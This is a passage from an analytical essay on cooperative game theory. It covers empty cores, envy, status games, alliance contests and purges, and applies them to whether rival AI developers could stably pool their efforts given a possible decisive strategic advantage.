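Their example of an empty core with outsiders held fixed comes from altruism. Three people each have one unit of a good. Person 1 values person 2's consumption twice as much as their own, person 2 feels the same about person 3, and person 3 about person 1. If person 1 holds any of the good, 1 and 2 both prefer to give it to 2. Then 2 and 3 prefer to pass it to 3, and 3 and 1 prefer to pass it back to 1, so no allocation is stable.

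They also give a condition that rules out such failures. A division that is stable among selfish players remains stable if no coalition can offer any member a lower material payoff that the member still prefers. The breakaway pair of developers violates this condition when β is above 0.4, since each accepts 3.5 instead of 4 for a better relative position.

Harm to outsiders can empty a core even when nobody cares about relative position. The standard example is the garbage game in Shapley and Shubik's *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (1969), where each player has a bag of garbage to dump in someone's yard. Abe's *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* describes how the members of a coalition dump their garbage on the outsiders, who dump theirs on the coalition. If everyone joins the coalition, there are no outsiders to dump on, so the players must dispose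 of all the garbage themselves.

Suppose there are three players with one bag of garbage each. Any pair can send its two bags to the third player and receive one in return, which leaves each member with half a bag. In a stable division, then, no pair could bear more than one bag, so the three players together could bear at most 1.5 bags. There are three bags, so the core is empty. Because the garbage never disappears, this is another essential constant-sum game, and the proof in the previous section applies.

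Players in the garbage game want an outsider because they need somewhere to dump their garbage, while developers with β above 0.4 want one because the outsider's loss improves their own relative position. Both motives affect coalition values in the same way, so evidence that rivals do not envy each other would not by itself show that they can pool stably. Stable pooling would also require that smaller alliances cannot gain at the expense of those they exclude.

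Abe studies a version in which players choose whose yard to use and cannot compensate one another afterwards. Suppose all three keep their own garbage and two of them consider breaking away. The third might dump its whole bag on one of them, who would then be no better off than before. If the pair fears this worst case, it stays, because the other member cannot compensate the one who gets the bag. In Shapley and Shubik's game, the pair leaves because its members can split the burden. Being able to make payments within a coalition usually helps sustain a large agreement, but here it helps the breakaway group.

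This cautious kind of stability is not necessarily attractive. Abe shows that it always holds when everyone dumps on the player with the least garbage, who has the least power to retaliate. If leavers instead expect the others to split up, or expect them to stay together, no arrangement in Abe's game is stable.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example of an empty core that likewise involves no concern for relative position. Its agents cannot communicate but cooperate because their decisions are correlated. When three such agents each pursue their own goals, they get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can get 8 each by compromising with each other, which cuts the third agent's payoff to 5. The pair therefore demands 8 each to join a wider agreement, and the third agent demands 15 because it expects the others to pursue their own goals if it refuses. No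 available outcome meets all three demands, so the core is empty.

The third agent's demand depends on a doubtful expectation, since the other two would do better as a pair. Treutlein proves that games of this type, where payoffs are sums of what each agent contributes, always have a stable outcome if leavers expect the outsiders to cooperate efficiently with each other but, within that limit, to do whatever is worst for the leavers. In the developer example, the threshold depends on when pairs would leave, so a lone leaver's expectations do not affect it.

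### Envy and the wish to be ahead

Some published models of envy would not affect the developers' equal split. In the best known, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person dislikes earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, earning more. Takanashi (2024), in *Analysis of the core under inequality-averse utility functions*, finds that stronger envy removes divisions from the core, while stronger sympathy for those who earn less does not always do so.

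Takanashi's 2017 paper in Japanese analyzes a three-player game in which all three together earn 25, players 2 and 3 earn 14 as a pair, and all other coalitions earn nothing. If players 2 and 3 receive equal amounts, player 1 can take up to 11 when nobody is envious. With an envy weight of 0.8 and no sympathy, the limit falls to about 9.5, because players 2 and 3 resent receiving less than player 1. The paper also proves that once envy has emptied the core of a three-player game, more envy never restores it. The same is true in the β model as long as the outsiders' reaction stays fixed, but in the free-riding example, greater rivalry changed that reaction and restored the core.

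In Takanashi's model, players compare themselves only with members of their own coalition. Three developers who split 12 equally get 4 each and have nobody to envy, while at least one member of any breakaway pair would get 3.5 or less. The equal split is therefore stable however strong their envy is. Extending the comparison to outsiders would not change this, because the excluded developer earns only 2 and gives the pair nothing to envy.

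The instability at 0.4 arises because developers value being further ahead. A developer that would give up a lot to avoid falling behind, but gains nothing from a lead, has no reason to abandon an equal split in this example. So statements about the danger of losing a race are weak evidence of a high β unless the speaker would also give something up to widen a lead.

The choice of comparison group can also change which partners are attractive. *The Last will be First, and the First Last* (Herings, Saulle and Seel, 2020) studies people who compare their pay with their own group's average and use that comparison to choose between groups that would pay them the same. When pay depends on productivity, less productive partners become desirable because they make everyone else in the group look better. The least productive people form groups first, and the most productive may end up without a productive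 group to join. Under the β model, a weak partner gives a developer no such advantage, because every rival counts equally whether inside or outside the coalition.

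## What happens when players care only about their rank?

Under the β model, a developer gains more from a large lead than from a small one, but in a status game only the order of finish matters. The pool's extra output, which kept the equal split stable at low β, therefore has no value unless it changes that order.

If the three developers care only about rank, an equal split of 12 leaves them in a three-way tie. A and B can leave, take 3.5 each and share first place, while C gets 2. A and B each earn less but rank higher. They would do the same if the pool earned 12,000, because an equal split would still leave all three tied. An unequal split would not keep them together either, since some pair could always leave and both rank higher by finishing first and second with 4 and 3.

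### Orderings as outcomes

In *Games of status*, Shubik (1971) first studied games in which players care only about status, and suggested pecking orders and potlatches as possible applications. Two players are pure competitors, because one can rise only if the other falls. Three or more can also combine against an individual, and Shubik found that the results then depend heavily on how much each rank is worth.

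Quint and Shubik (1997), in *Games of Status and Wealth and Status Part II*, define the outcome of a status game as an ordering of the players. With four players, the outcome [3 1 4 2] puts player 3 first, player 1 second, player 4 third and player 2 last. Each player attaches a payoff to each place and never prefers a lower place to a higher one. Quint and Shubik also describe a version with ties but analyze only strict orders.

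Suppose any two of three players can impose a ranking. If the ranking is A, B, C, then B and C can both move up by putting A last. The ranking is then B, C, A, and C and A can both move up by putting B last.

| Current order | Who breaks away | New order | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B and C | B, C, A | B rises to first, C to second |
| B, C, A | C and A | C, A, B | C rises to first, A to second |
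| C, A, B | A and B | A, B, C | A rises to first, B to second |

The other three possible orders form a second cycle of the same kind, so the core is empty. The core is also empty for a larger group if everyone except the leader can impose an order, because they can all move up one place by moving the leader to last place.

The theorem about constant-sum games does not cover this case directly, because it assumes that players can divide the total however they like, and ranks cannot be divided. Suppose only first place is worth anything and the order is A, B, C. Player B would like to replace A, but C gains nothing by rising to second and has no reason to help. No pair can make both its members better off, so all six possible orders are stable. If B can pay C for its support, the contest becomes the three-player majority game, and no order is stable.

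In *Games of Status*, Quint and Shubik (2001) add a transferable resource to obtain what they call games of wealth and status. *Games of Status Part I* gives historical examples of people trading wealth for status. Rich men bought knighthoods, and before the French Revolution at least fifteen hundred people bought offices that made them noble through the Paris chamber.

Payments can make an order stable if players value both money and rank, but players who care only about rank would ignore them. Suppose first place is worth 2 in money, second place 1 and third place nothing, and any two players can take the top two places. Each pair needs at least 3 to stay, so the three players need at least 4.5 in total, but the places are worth only 3. If the full group also earned 1.5 in cash that a breakaway pair would forgo, it could keep the order A, B, C, charge A 0.5, and pay B 0.5 and C 1.5. Each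 player would then have 1.5 in total, and no pair could do better by leaving.

The 2001 paper also distinguishes between authoritarian games, in which a coalition can assign places to players outside it, and oligarchic games, in which it cannot. With three players the distinction disappears, because once two players take first and second place, only third is left. With four or more, an authoritarian coalition can choose which rival finishes last. Quint and Shubik examine when a core exists in oligarchic games. For authoritarian games, they instead look for a way to measure the value of each player's prospects.

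Experiments on status games give some idea of how people settle on an order. *Sequential games of status* (Laing and Morrison, 1974) reports three laboratory studies in which groups of three played a series of games and each player tried to finish with the highest total score. The paper's game-theoretic solution predicted the resulting ranks much better with an added rule that players who team up keep their existing order relative to each other. Neither version predicted which players would team up, but a separate behavioral theory did much better at this. The rule about order would not by itself stop the three-player cycle, because both partners keep their order at every step.

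### Coalitions that compete for rank

*Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) studies societies in which partners, unlike those in the cycle, are not free to agree on any order between themselves. Each agent, which may be a person, a family or a faction, has a fixed individual strength, and agent 1 is the strongest. A *power relation* specifies which of any two coalitions with no members in common is stronger. It allows no ties or circles, and if two coalitions are each stronger than a different opponent, together they are stronger than the two opponents combined.

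The agents divide into coalitions. All members of a stronger coalition rank above all members of a weaker one, and within each coalition, stronger agents rank higher. Each agent cares only about ranking as high as possible.

Fixing the order within coalitions is enough to stabilize the three-player case. Suppose the agents are so nearly equal that two always beat one, and agents 1 and 3 form a coalition against agent 2. Agent 3 then ranks second overall, behind agent 1. Agent 2 would like to replace agent 1 as agent 3's partner, but agent 3 would still rank second and has no reason to switch.

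A coalition of everyone is much harder to sustain. Its members rank by individual strength, so if the others can together overpower agent 1, the strongest, they can leave and each move up a place. Piccione and Razin prove that their model has a stable arrangement with this ranking if and only if agent 1 is stronger than all the others combined.

The main example has seven agents so close in strength that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. At the start, agents 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the leading coalition, 2 and 6 form another, and 4 is alone.

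| Arrangement | Ranking, from first to last |
|---|---|
| {1,3,5,7}, {2,6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| After 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1: {3,5,7}, {2,6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| After 1, 2, 4 and 6 unite: {1,2,4,6}, {3,5,7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Agents 3, 5 and 7 can stay on top without agent 1, because three still outnumber two. If they drop agent 1, each of them moves up one place and agent 1 falls from first to sixth. The original arrangement is therefore not in the core.

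When larger coalitions always beat smaller ones, the core is empty with seven or more agents, according to a result that Piccione and Razin report from an unpublished 2004 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The proof narrows down what a stable arrangement could look like and then shows that some group would upset it.

1. The weakest coalition can have at most two members. In a larger one, everyone except the strongest member could leave together and move up a place.
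2. Each coalition can have at most one member more than the next strongest. If it had two more, all but its strongest member could leave, still outnumber the next coalition and gain a place.
3. The leading coalition must have at least three members and the second at least two. Otherwise, agents lower down could combine and rise.
4. If only one agent were outside the top two coalitions, the largest possible sizes would be three, two and one, which makes six agents. If nobody were outside them, there would be at most five. With seven agents, at least two are outside.
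5. Two of these outsiders can join the second coalition, which then outnumbers the first. Its original members pass at least three agents and fall behind at most two newcomers, so they gain, and the newcomers gain as well.

With six agents, a stable arrangement exists if agents 1, 5 and 6 can beat 2, 3 and 4. Agents 1, 5 and 6 lead, 3 and 4 come next, and agent 2, the second-strongest individual, is alone in last place. Agent 2 would like to replace agent 1 at the top, but 5 and 6 would not rank any higher with 2 as their leader.

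The result requires agents of nearly equal strength. If one is stronger than all the rest combined, the coalition of everyone is in the core, because the others cannot improve their rank by leaving. Near-equal strength makes the leader replaceable here, even though it might seem to make agreement easier.

### Stability through retaliation

Because the core is so often empty, Piccione and Razin propose a weaker test that accounts for retaliation. A breakaway passes if all its members gain and no coalition of outsiders can respond by making any member worse off than before the breakaway. Only responses that pass the same test count. An arrangement is stable if no breakaway from it passes.

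The seven-agent arrangement is stable in this sense. If agents 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1, then agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 can all improve their ranks by forming the largest coalition, which pushes 3, 5 and 7 into the last three places. This threat is more credible than the hostile response Ray objected to, because everyone who would carry it out gains.

A stable arrangement of this kind always exists. Each response in a chain must come from a stronger coalition than the one before, and the power relation has no cycles, so every chain ends. One can then work backwards to determine which breakaways pass the test. Any arrangement in the core is also stable, because no one can profit by breaking away from it.

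The test excludes the members of a breakaway from the immediate response to it. This helps guarantee that a stable arrangement exists, but it also limits how far ahead the agents look. After 1, 2, 4 and 6 unite, agents 2, 4 and 6 could drop agent 1 in turn. Then 1, 3, 5 and 7 could reunite and retake the top four places, which would put 3, 5 and 7 back where they started. If 3, 5 and 7 foresaw this, the original threat might not deter them. Piccione and Razin acknowledge that their agents do not consistently foresee where a breakaway will lead, and say the objection applies to every cooperative approach they know of.

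Some arrangements remain stable however a coalition's strength depends on its members, as long as the ranking of individuals stays the same. In one such arrangement, every other agent, starting with the strongest, joins the leading coalition, and the procedure repeats with the remaining agents until nobody is left. With eight agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, this gives {1,3,5,7}, {2,6}, {4} and {8}. The only other possibilities come from adding the weakest available agent to a coalition, as in {1,3,5,7,8}, {2,6} and {4}.

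This spread keeps the excluded agents from overpowering the leaders. In the seven-agent example, 1 is stronger than 2, 3 is stronger than 4, and 5 is stronger than 6, so the leading coalition beats all the others combined. Its members also have no reason to join the excluded agents. If agent 3 left on its own to join 2, 4 and 6, it would still rank second. Agent 5 would likewise remain third, and 7 fourth.

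The structure depends heavily on its leader. If agent 1 disappears, the same procedure puts agents 2, 4 and 6 in the leading coalition, 3 and 7 in the next, and 5 alone. The previously excluded agents take over, and the former leaders split up. If agent 7 disappears instead, nothing else changes. So even an alliance held together by retaliation may become unstable if it loses one member.

### Comparisons within a group

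Quint and Shubik also study *secession games*, in which players can leave and form smaller societies, each with its own hierarchy. A player who cares only about its rank within its own society can become first by forming a society of one. If it compares itself with everyone, leaving improves its rank only if it moves ahead of others.

In the model of Herings and colleagues, people compare their pay only with that of others in their own group, and use this comparison only to break ties between groups. A group's output depends on its members' productivity and its size, up to a maximum rate. Pay is either *individualistic*, with each member earning in proportion to their own productivity, or *egalitarian*, with members splitting the output equally.

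Suppose five people could produce 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Alone they produce nothing, but any group of two or more produces the sum of its members' amounts. Under individualistic pay, each person earns the same in any productive group and therefore wants the least productive partners available. The two least productive people pair up, since neither can find a less productive partner. The people who produce 3 and 4 pair up next, and the most productive person is left alone, so total output is 10. Under egalitarian pay, the people who produce 5 and 4 pair up, as do those who produce 3 and 2. The least productive person is left alone, and total output is 14.

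Herings and colleagues find the same segregation in general, with productive groups forming among people of similar productivity. They also prove that the core is never empty in either society. Under individualistic pay, the least productive person's favorite group is also the best that its other members could join, so no member would gain by leaving. The same reasoning then applies to the people who remain. The three-player cycle has no such starting group, because one member of any pair can do better with someone else.

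The result changes when people are willing to sacrifice pay for a better relative position. Herings and colleagues consider a person who puts weight μ on pay and 1 − μ on the difference between that pay and the group average. The person's payoff is then

own pay − (1 − μ) × (average pay in the group).

When μ is close to 1, the earlier results hold. When μ is close to 0 and players differ in productivity, everyone stays alone under individualistic pay, because nobody wants to be the least productive member of a group. For values in between, the core can be empty.

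In the example, four people have productivities of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.25. A pair produces 80 percent of its members' combined productivity, a group of three or four produces all of it, and a person alone produces nothing. With μ at 0.75, each person subtracts a quarter of the group's average pay.

| Groups | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0 |
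| {1,2,4}, {3} | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.06 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Persons 1 and 2 replace 3 with 4, whose low pay makes their own look better. Person 4 then leaves to pair with 3, because comparison with 3 alone is less painful than comparison with both 1 and 2. Persons 1 and 2 produce less as a pair, so they reunite with 3 and the cycle starts again.

### Partners or outsiders

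A group can therefore become unstable when its members compare themselves with their partners, but this comparison gives them no reason to hurt those they exclude. When persons 1 and 2 drop person 3, they benefit from person 4's low pay. They don't benefit from person 3's loss, because person 3 no longer counts in their comparison after leaving the group. In Piccione and Razin's model, by contrast, agents 3, 5 and 7 gain because agent 1 falls below them.

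In a pool of all three developers, every rival is also a partner, so comparing oneself with partners is the same as comparing oneself with all rivals until somebody leaves. The equal split holds if a departing pair would compare only its own members, as it did in Takanashi's model of envy. But if the two would still compare themselves with the developer they left behind, they leave for a better rank. Rival companies or states would presumably still make that comparison, because an excluded rival remains a competitor.

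Comparison with outsiders causes less instability when it only breaks ties. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) considers agents who care first about which coalition they belong to and only then about how everyone else groups. If two such societies have the same preferences over partners, they have the same stable arrangements, whatever their members think about the other coalitions. So a developer that considers its rivals only when choosing between otherwise equally good alliances adds no instability by doing so, though preferences over partners can still form a cycle on their own, as they do in Conitzer and Sandholm's example.

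## When does a winner-take-all prize make an alliance worth less than its parts?

In most of the examples so far, pooling produced a surplus that the players could not divide stably. A winner-take-all prize can also make two allies worth less together than apart, which leaves no surplus to divide. This happens when winning takes effort and the allies expect to fight each other for the prize afterwards.

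### The cost of competing

Economists often model a race of this kind as a lottery contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Contestants pay for their effort whether they win or not. If a contestant spends x, its rivals spend y in total and winning is worth V to it, it expects to net

V × x/(x + y) − x.

Each extra unit of effort adds y/(x + y)² to its chance of winning, so it keeps adding effort until V × y/(x + y)² falls to 1.

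With three equal contestants and a prize of 1, each spends 2/9, wins a third of the time and nets 1/9. Together they spend two thirds of the prize trying to win it. Because of this waste, the game is not constant-sum, and the three have a strong reason to pool. If they agreed not to compete and split the prize equally, each would get 1/3.

### Two allies against one

Now suppose A and B form an alliance against C. They combine their efforts, but each decides alone how much effort to make, and if they beat C they must fight each other for the prize. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, argue that allies in this position will put little effort into winning. Working backwards from that second fight shows why.

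1. In the second contest, A and B each spend 1/4 and win half the time, so each nets 1/4. Beating C is therefore worth only 1/4 to each of them, while C would keep the whole prize.
2. In the first contest, A and B spend 1/25 between them and C spends 4/25. The alliance wins one time in five.
3. Each ally nets 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03, and C nets 4/5 − 4/25 = 0.64.

The pair is worth 0.06, compared with 0.22 for two separate contestants, so superadditivity fails. Conitzer and Sandholm's usual defense of superadditivity, that a merged group can always act as if it had not merged, does not apply here. If the alliance wins, A and B still face a second contest, which they can avoid only by dissolving the alliance.

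If A and B make a binding agreement to split the prize equally, there is no second contest between them, and beating C is worth 1/2 to each. But each ally would still prefer the other to make the effort. Together they spend 1/9 while C spends 2/9, so the alliance wins a third of the time. If they share the effort equally, each ally nets 1/9, the same as it would get alone, while C's payoff rises from 1/9 to 4/9.

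The pair gains only if the two allies merge fully, sharing one budget and dividing the proceeds between them. The merged pair then competes with C as an equal. Each side spends 1/4 and nets 1/4, so each ally nets 1/8.

| Arrangement | Pair's chance of winning | Each ally nets | Outsider nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | no pair | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Pair that must later fight | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
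| Pair with a binding split, separate efforts | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Fully merged pair | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All three pool and split equally | no contest | 0.33 | no outsider | 1 |

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, derive the payoffs when the allies later fight over the prize and when they are bound to split it. In both cases the alliance reduces the total wasted on competition, but C receives all of the gain.

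A and B would not gain from coordinating their spending without agreeing on how to split the prize. Coordination would raise their chance of winning from 1/5 to 1/3, but C would spend more in response, and A and B would still have to fight each other over the prize. Each would net about 0.028, slightly less than before. A joint research program is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement on who will own the result.

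### How general is the loss?

Esteban and Sákovics use a different cost function, in which each unit of effort costs more than the last, and reach the same conclusion. With three equal players, each ally nets 0.151 instead of the 0.222 it would get without the alliance, while the outsider's payoff rises from 0.222 to about 0.41. They also calculated the results for every distribution of strength among the three players. The allies' combined payoff is always lower than if they had stayed separate, so side payments between them could not make both better off.

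Esteban and Sákovics model allies who each place some value on a victory by the other. If the players are equally strong, the alliance still makes both allies worse off unless their aims are identical, although the loss shrinks as their aims converge.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. Esteban and Sákovics cite earlier models in which players cannot vary their effort and an alliance is stronger than the sum of its members' strengths. In those models, two of the three players always form an alliance. In their own earlier work, they found that alliances may also form if the members can share the prize without a fight, at least when the third player is much weaker than the other two combined.

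Since pooling compute, data or research might well make allies more effective, it matters how large the improvement would have to be. Suppose each unit of effort counts k times as much inside the alliance as outside it. In the lottery contest, allies who must later fight each net

k(k + 2) / [4(k + 4)²].

This exceeds 1/9 only when k is above about 5.2, so the allies gain only if pooling makes them more than five times as effective. With a binding split, each ally nets k(k + 1) / [2(k + 2)²], which exceeds 1/9 for any k above 1. Ordinary research synergies would therefore justify an alliance whose members can settle the split in advance, but not one whose members expect to fight over the result.

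### When all three pool

If all three agree to split the prize, the surplus is large because nobody spends anything on competing. Whether any division is stable depends on what happens after someone leaves. In one case, allies can bind themselves to an equal split but choose their efforts separately.

If one player leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 4/9. Each of the three would then demand at least 4/9 to stay, a total of 4/3, which is more than the whole prize, so the core is empty. If the other two disband, the leaver gets only 1/9. No pair can get more than 2/9 by leaving, so the equal split is stable. A player who puts probability p on the others staying together expects 1/9 + p/3 from leaving, and prefers to leave when p is above 2/3.

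The two players left behind net 1/9 each whether they stay together or compete separately, so it is hard to predict which they will do. Concern for relative position breaks this tie. At a relative-position weight of β, all players spend 1 + β/2 times as much as they would at β = 0, because winning now also keeps the prize from a rival. At β = 1, three separate contestants would together spend as much as the prize is worth. For any β above 0, the two left behind prefer to compete separately, since staying together would give the leaver a large lead. A leaver who foresees this expects only a three-way contest, so the full pool is stable for every β between 0 and 1. Rivalry also protected the pool in the example of published safety methods.

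The result is clearer for the other two kinds of alliance. If the remaining pair merged fully, a leaver would get only 1/4, less than the 1/3 it gets in the pool, so the equal split is stable however the others react. If the pair would have to fight later, a leaver would get 0.64 as long as the pair stayed together. But each member of the pair would then net 0.03, compared with 1/9 if they disbanded, so they would rather disband and the leaver could not count on the 0.64.

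Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, studies the same question for any number of identical players. A parameter ρ measures how much value a winning group loses when its members divide the prize. Each member of a winning group of size s receives

V / s^ρ.

At ρ = 1 the members share the prize without loss, and at ρ = 2 they receive what they would have left after an all-out fight over it. Larger groups compete less hard because each member has less to gain and more reason to leave the effort to the other members. Mergers therefore help outsiders, as long as the merged group still competes.

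Under the delta assumption from the discussion of outsiders, the rest of a group stays together when one member leaves, and the only stable arrangement is for everyone to compete alone, whatever the value of ρ. Under the gamma assumption, the group breaks up completely, and the full pool can withstand individual departures when ρ is below 2.

Sánchez-Pagés also lets players form groups one after another, so that each can foresee how the rest will respond. When sharing causes no loss, the first player can stand alone while all the others unite against it. When sharing causes some loss, the full pool can form instead. In an example with five players, a prize of 100 and ρ = 1.5, each player gets 9 in the full pool and 4 if all compete alone. A player standing alone against the other four would get 79, and they would get 1.1 each. The four would not stay together for 1.1 each, so the first player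 cannot get the 79 and proposes the full pool.

Superadditivity also fails for the grand coalition in the five-player example. The full pool is worth about 45, while four allies and a lone player are worth about 83 in total. The full pool forms only because the four-against-one split, despite its higher total, would collapse.

### The alliance puzzle

Given these disadvantages, economists have asked why people form alliances in conflicts at all. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that spending limits may be one answer, because limits of an intermediate size can overcome both free-riding and the prospect of internal conflict. This result depends on the details of the contest. In the lottery contest above, an equal cap on each player's spending in each round reduces the allies' loss when the cap is tight, but does not produce a gain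 at any level. If scarce chips or capital already keep developers from spending as much as they would like, the unconstrained figures probably overstate how much they would lose by forming an alliance.

Another answer is that free-riding makes the whole contest less fierce. In *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (2004), Garfinkel analyzes alliances that compete for sole control of a resource, which the winning members then use in joint production. When several alliances form, they all spend less, so players can gain even though each alliance is a weak competitor. A race among three developers has too few players for this mechanism, which requires more than one alliance.

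Laboratory subjects do not follow the theory closely. For a 2010 working version of *Brothers in arms*, Ke and colleagues ran a contest with 240 students in Munich. Each student played 12 rounds with changing partners and opponents. In the main treatments, two allies competed with a lone player for a prize of 450 tokens. If the allies won, they split the prize equally in one treatment and fought over it in another. Another group played only the two-person fight, as strangers.

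In theory, the allies should have spent 50 tokens between them when they expected to split the prize and 18 when they expected to fight over it. In the later rounds, they spent about 150 when they expected to split, roughly as much as the lone player. Expecting a fight did not significantly reduce their spending. Their later fights with each other used up 76 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent in theory and 80 percent among strangers. At that rate, winning the first contest was worth about 12 percent of the prize to each ally, half its value in the theory.

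The published version reported results closer to the theory. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), the allies together spent only half as much as the lone player even when they knew they would share the prize peacefully. They spent even less when they expected to fight over it. Former allies also fought each other harder than strangers did. The two versions differ on how much a future fight weakens an alliance, but neither found that winning together made the allies gentler with each other.

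The experimenters assigned these alliances, so the results do not show who would choose to join one. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players decide, and found that weakly motivated players tend to seek alliances to free-ride, while strongly motivated players prefer to compete alone. Players who had chosen their alliance also seemed to try harder, which partly offsets the problem. If AI developers behave similarly, those offering to join forces may be the ones with the least to contribute.

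Allies may also fight each other when they could share the prize peacefully. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) tested this with 282 students. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or fight over it, and one vote to fight was usually enough to start a fight. Winning alliances fought 24 percent of the time when the split on offer was equal and 54.5 percent of the time when it was 70 to 30. Allies also put less effort into winning when the split was unequal. Non-binding promises to share peacefully made no significant difference.

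The player offered 30 percent would have received 135 tokens by accepting. Fighting would bring 112.5 in theory, and only 60 given the 165 tokens that former allies actually spent on average. Ke and colleagues note that a concern for relative payoff could explain the choice to fight. For players who compare themselves only with their ally, giving up 75 tokens to escape the unequal split makes sense if β is above about 0.3. So even an enforceable split may need to be fairly equal if the weaker member can still start a fight.

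### Winners who purge their allies

Allies who cannot commit to a division of the prize may turn on each other repeatedly. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this process. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total can eliminate the rest. The survivors can then do the same among themselves. Once the eliminations stop, the remaining players divide the prize in proportion to their power. Eliminating players uses up no resources, unlike fighting in the contest model.

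A group is self-enforcing if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the others and safe from a further purge. A pair is almost never self-enforcing, because the stronger player can expel the weaker. The instability of pairs can therefore hold a group of three together. Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A and B could expel C, but B would then expel A. A foresees this and refuses to join B, and the other pairs fail in the same way.

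If these players could commit to sharing the prize, they would be playing the three-player majority game, whose core is empty. Without commitment, neither member of a pair can trust the other to share, so a two-party alliance is unattractive and the full group is stable against breakaways.

The strongest player can be excluded from the ruling group. Suppose D joins with a power of 10. D is weaker than A, B and C combined but stronger than any two of them, so anyone who helped D expel a third player would be expelled next. A, B and C therefore expel D. If the four powers are instead 2, 4, 7 and 10, none of the three strongest players can overpower the other two, and they expel the weakest.

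Acemoglu and colleagues show that when a simple majority decides, adding or removing one member of a self-enforcing group leaves a group that is not self-enforcing. If the members have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. A group usually survives small changes in its members' power, but large ones can break it. In a group whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest member could expel both partners if its power rose above 7. A pool of AI developers would face this danger if one member's computing capacity grew much faster than the others'.

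### What kind of prize is advanced AI?

If the prize is mostly revenue, companies can divide it through shares in a joint firm, and courts can enforce the division. A full merger of two developers then resembles the pair whose members each net 1/8. If the developers keep separate budgets, they gain only to the extent that pooling makes them more effective.

Companies that develop a system together may still compete to sell it. Esteban and Sákovics give the example of two firms that join forces in a patent race and, if they win, become rivals in the product market. Such rivalry uses up only part of the prize, but in the lottery contest without research synergies, two allies gain only if it uses up less than about 6 percent, even when they choose their effort jointly. A pool of all three competitors does better than open competition as long as rivalry uses up less than two thirds of the prize.

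An alliance is hardest to justify when the prize is control over a system that confers a decisive strategic advantage. The partner that ends up in control could dominate the other, and no court could compel it to share. Sánchez-Pagés points out that a fair lottery among the members is equivalent to an equal split, so partners could still agree to draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. But the loser would have to accept the draw, and any compensation would have to come from a winner it could no longer threaten. Unless the partners can commit to sharing control before either has it, two states that ally to win such a race are in the same position as the pair that nets 0.03 each.

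## How strong must the belief in a decisive AI advantage be to prevent pooling?

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Developers and states have to choose partners before they know, so whether the core is empty depends on how likely they think such an advantage is and how much they think it would be worth. If they think it would be worth a lot, the core is empty even if they put its probability at only a few percent.

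### A gamble between two games

Suppose the three developers care only about their own payoffs and put probability p on a decisive outcome. In that outcome, AI yields a prize W, which any two of them would take from the third, as in the majority game. Otherwise, they get the payoffs of the running example, where the full pool earns 12 and a pair earns 7. The formulas below are original and follow from this setup.

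The full pool expects pW + 12(1 − p), and a pair expects pW + 7(1 − p). The core is non-empty if the pool's value is at least half the sum of the three pair values:

pW + 12(1 − p) ≥ 1.5 × [pW + 7(1 − p)].

Collecting terms gives 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 0.5pW, or

(1 − p) ≥ pW/3.

The ordinary game's total payoff exceeds what stability requires by 1.5, while the prize game's falls short by W/2. If p is the probability of the prize game, the core is nonempty as long as 1.5(1 − p) ≥ pW/2. With W = 12, a prize equal to everything the pool would ordinarily earn, the core is empty once p exceeds 20 percent. With W = 120, the threshold drops to about 2.4 percent.

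If a pair beats the third developer with probability q, the condition becomes 1.5(1 − p) ≥ pW(1.5q − 1), for any q from 2/3 to 1.

| Prize W | Highest p with a non-empty core, pair certain to win | Highest p, pair wins 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 71% |
| 12 | 20% | 38% |
| 120 | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.62% |

At q = 2/3, a pair's chance of winning is only proportional to its size, so the prize gives it no extra reason to leave, and the core is non-empty for every p and W. For the pool to break up, developers must therefore believe both that the prize is enormous and that two of them together could be fairly sure of shutting out the third.

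The prize also adds no instability if A is so far ahead that it would win alone, or if nobody could win without A. In either case A has a veto, so the pool can promise A the whole prize and still split the ordinary payoffs equally without giving any group a reason to leave.

A little concern for relative position makes the limit much tighter. At β = 0.2, the highest tolerable p for W = 12 falls from 20 to about 10 percent. This β is half the level that empties the core in the running example without any prize.

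The formula does not include the loser's suffering, because a pool of all three developers has no loser. If each developer dreads being dominated but would gain little from dominating anyone, so that W is only 1, the core survives until p reaches 75 percent, however terrible it would be to lose. A pair leaves the pool because it wants the prize. Fear of a rival's victory is a reason to join a full pool, provided that the pool can stop any member from seizing the advantage for itself.

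All these limits assume that the developers sign a binding agreement before they learn whether the advantage is decisive. If they can renegotiate after learning that it is, they are back in the majority game, where no division is stable, however small p was at the start.

### Why some people expect a decisive advantage

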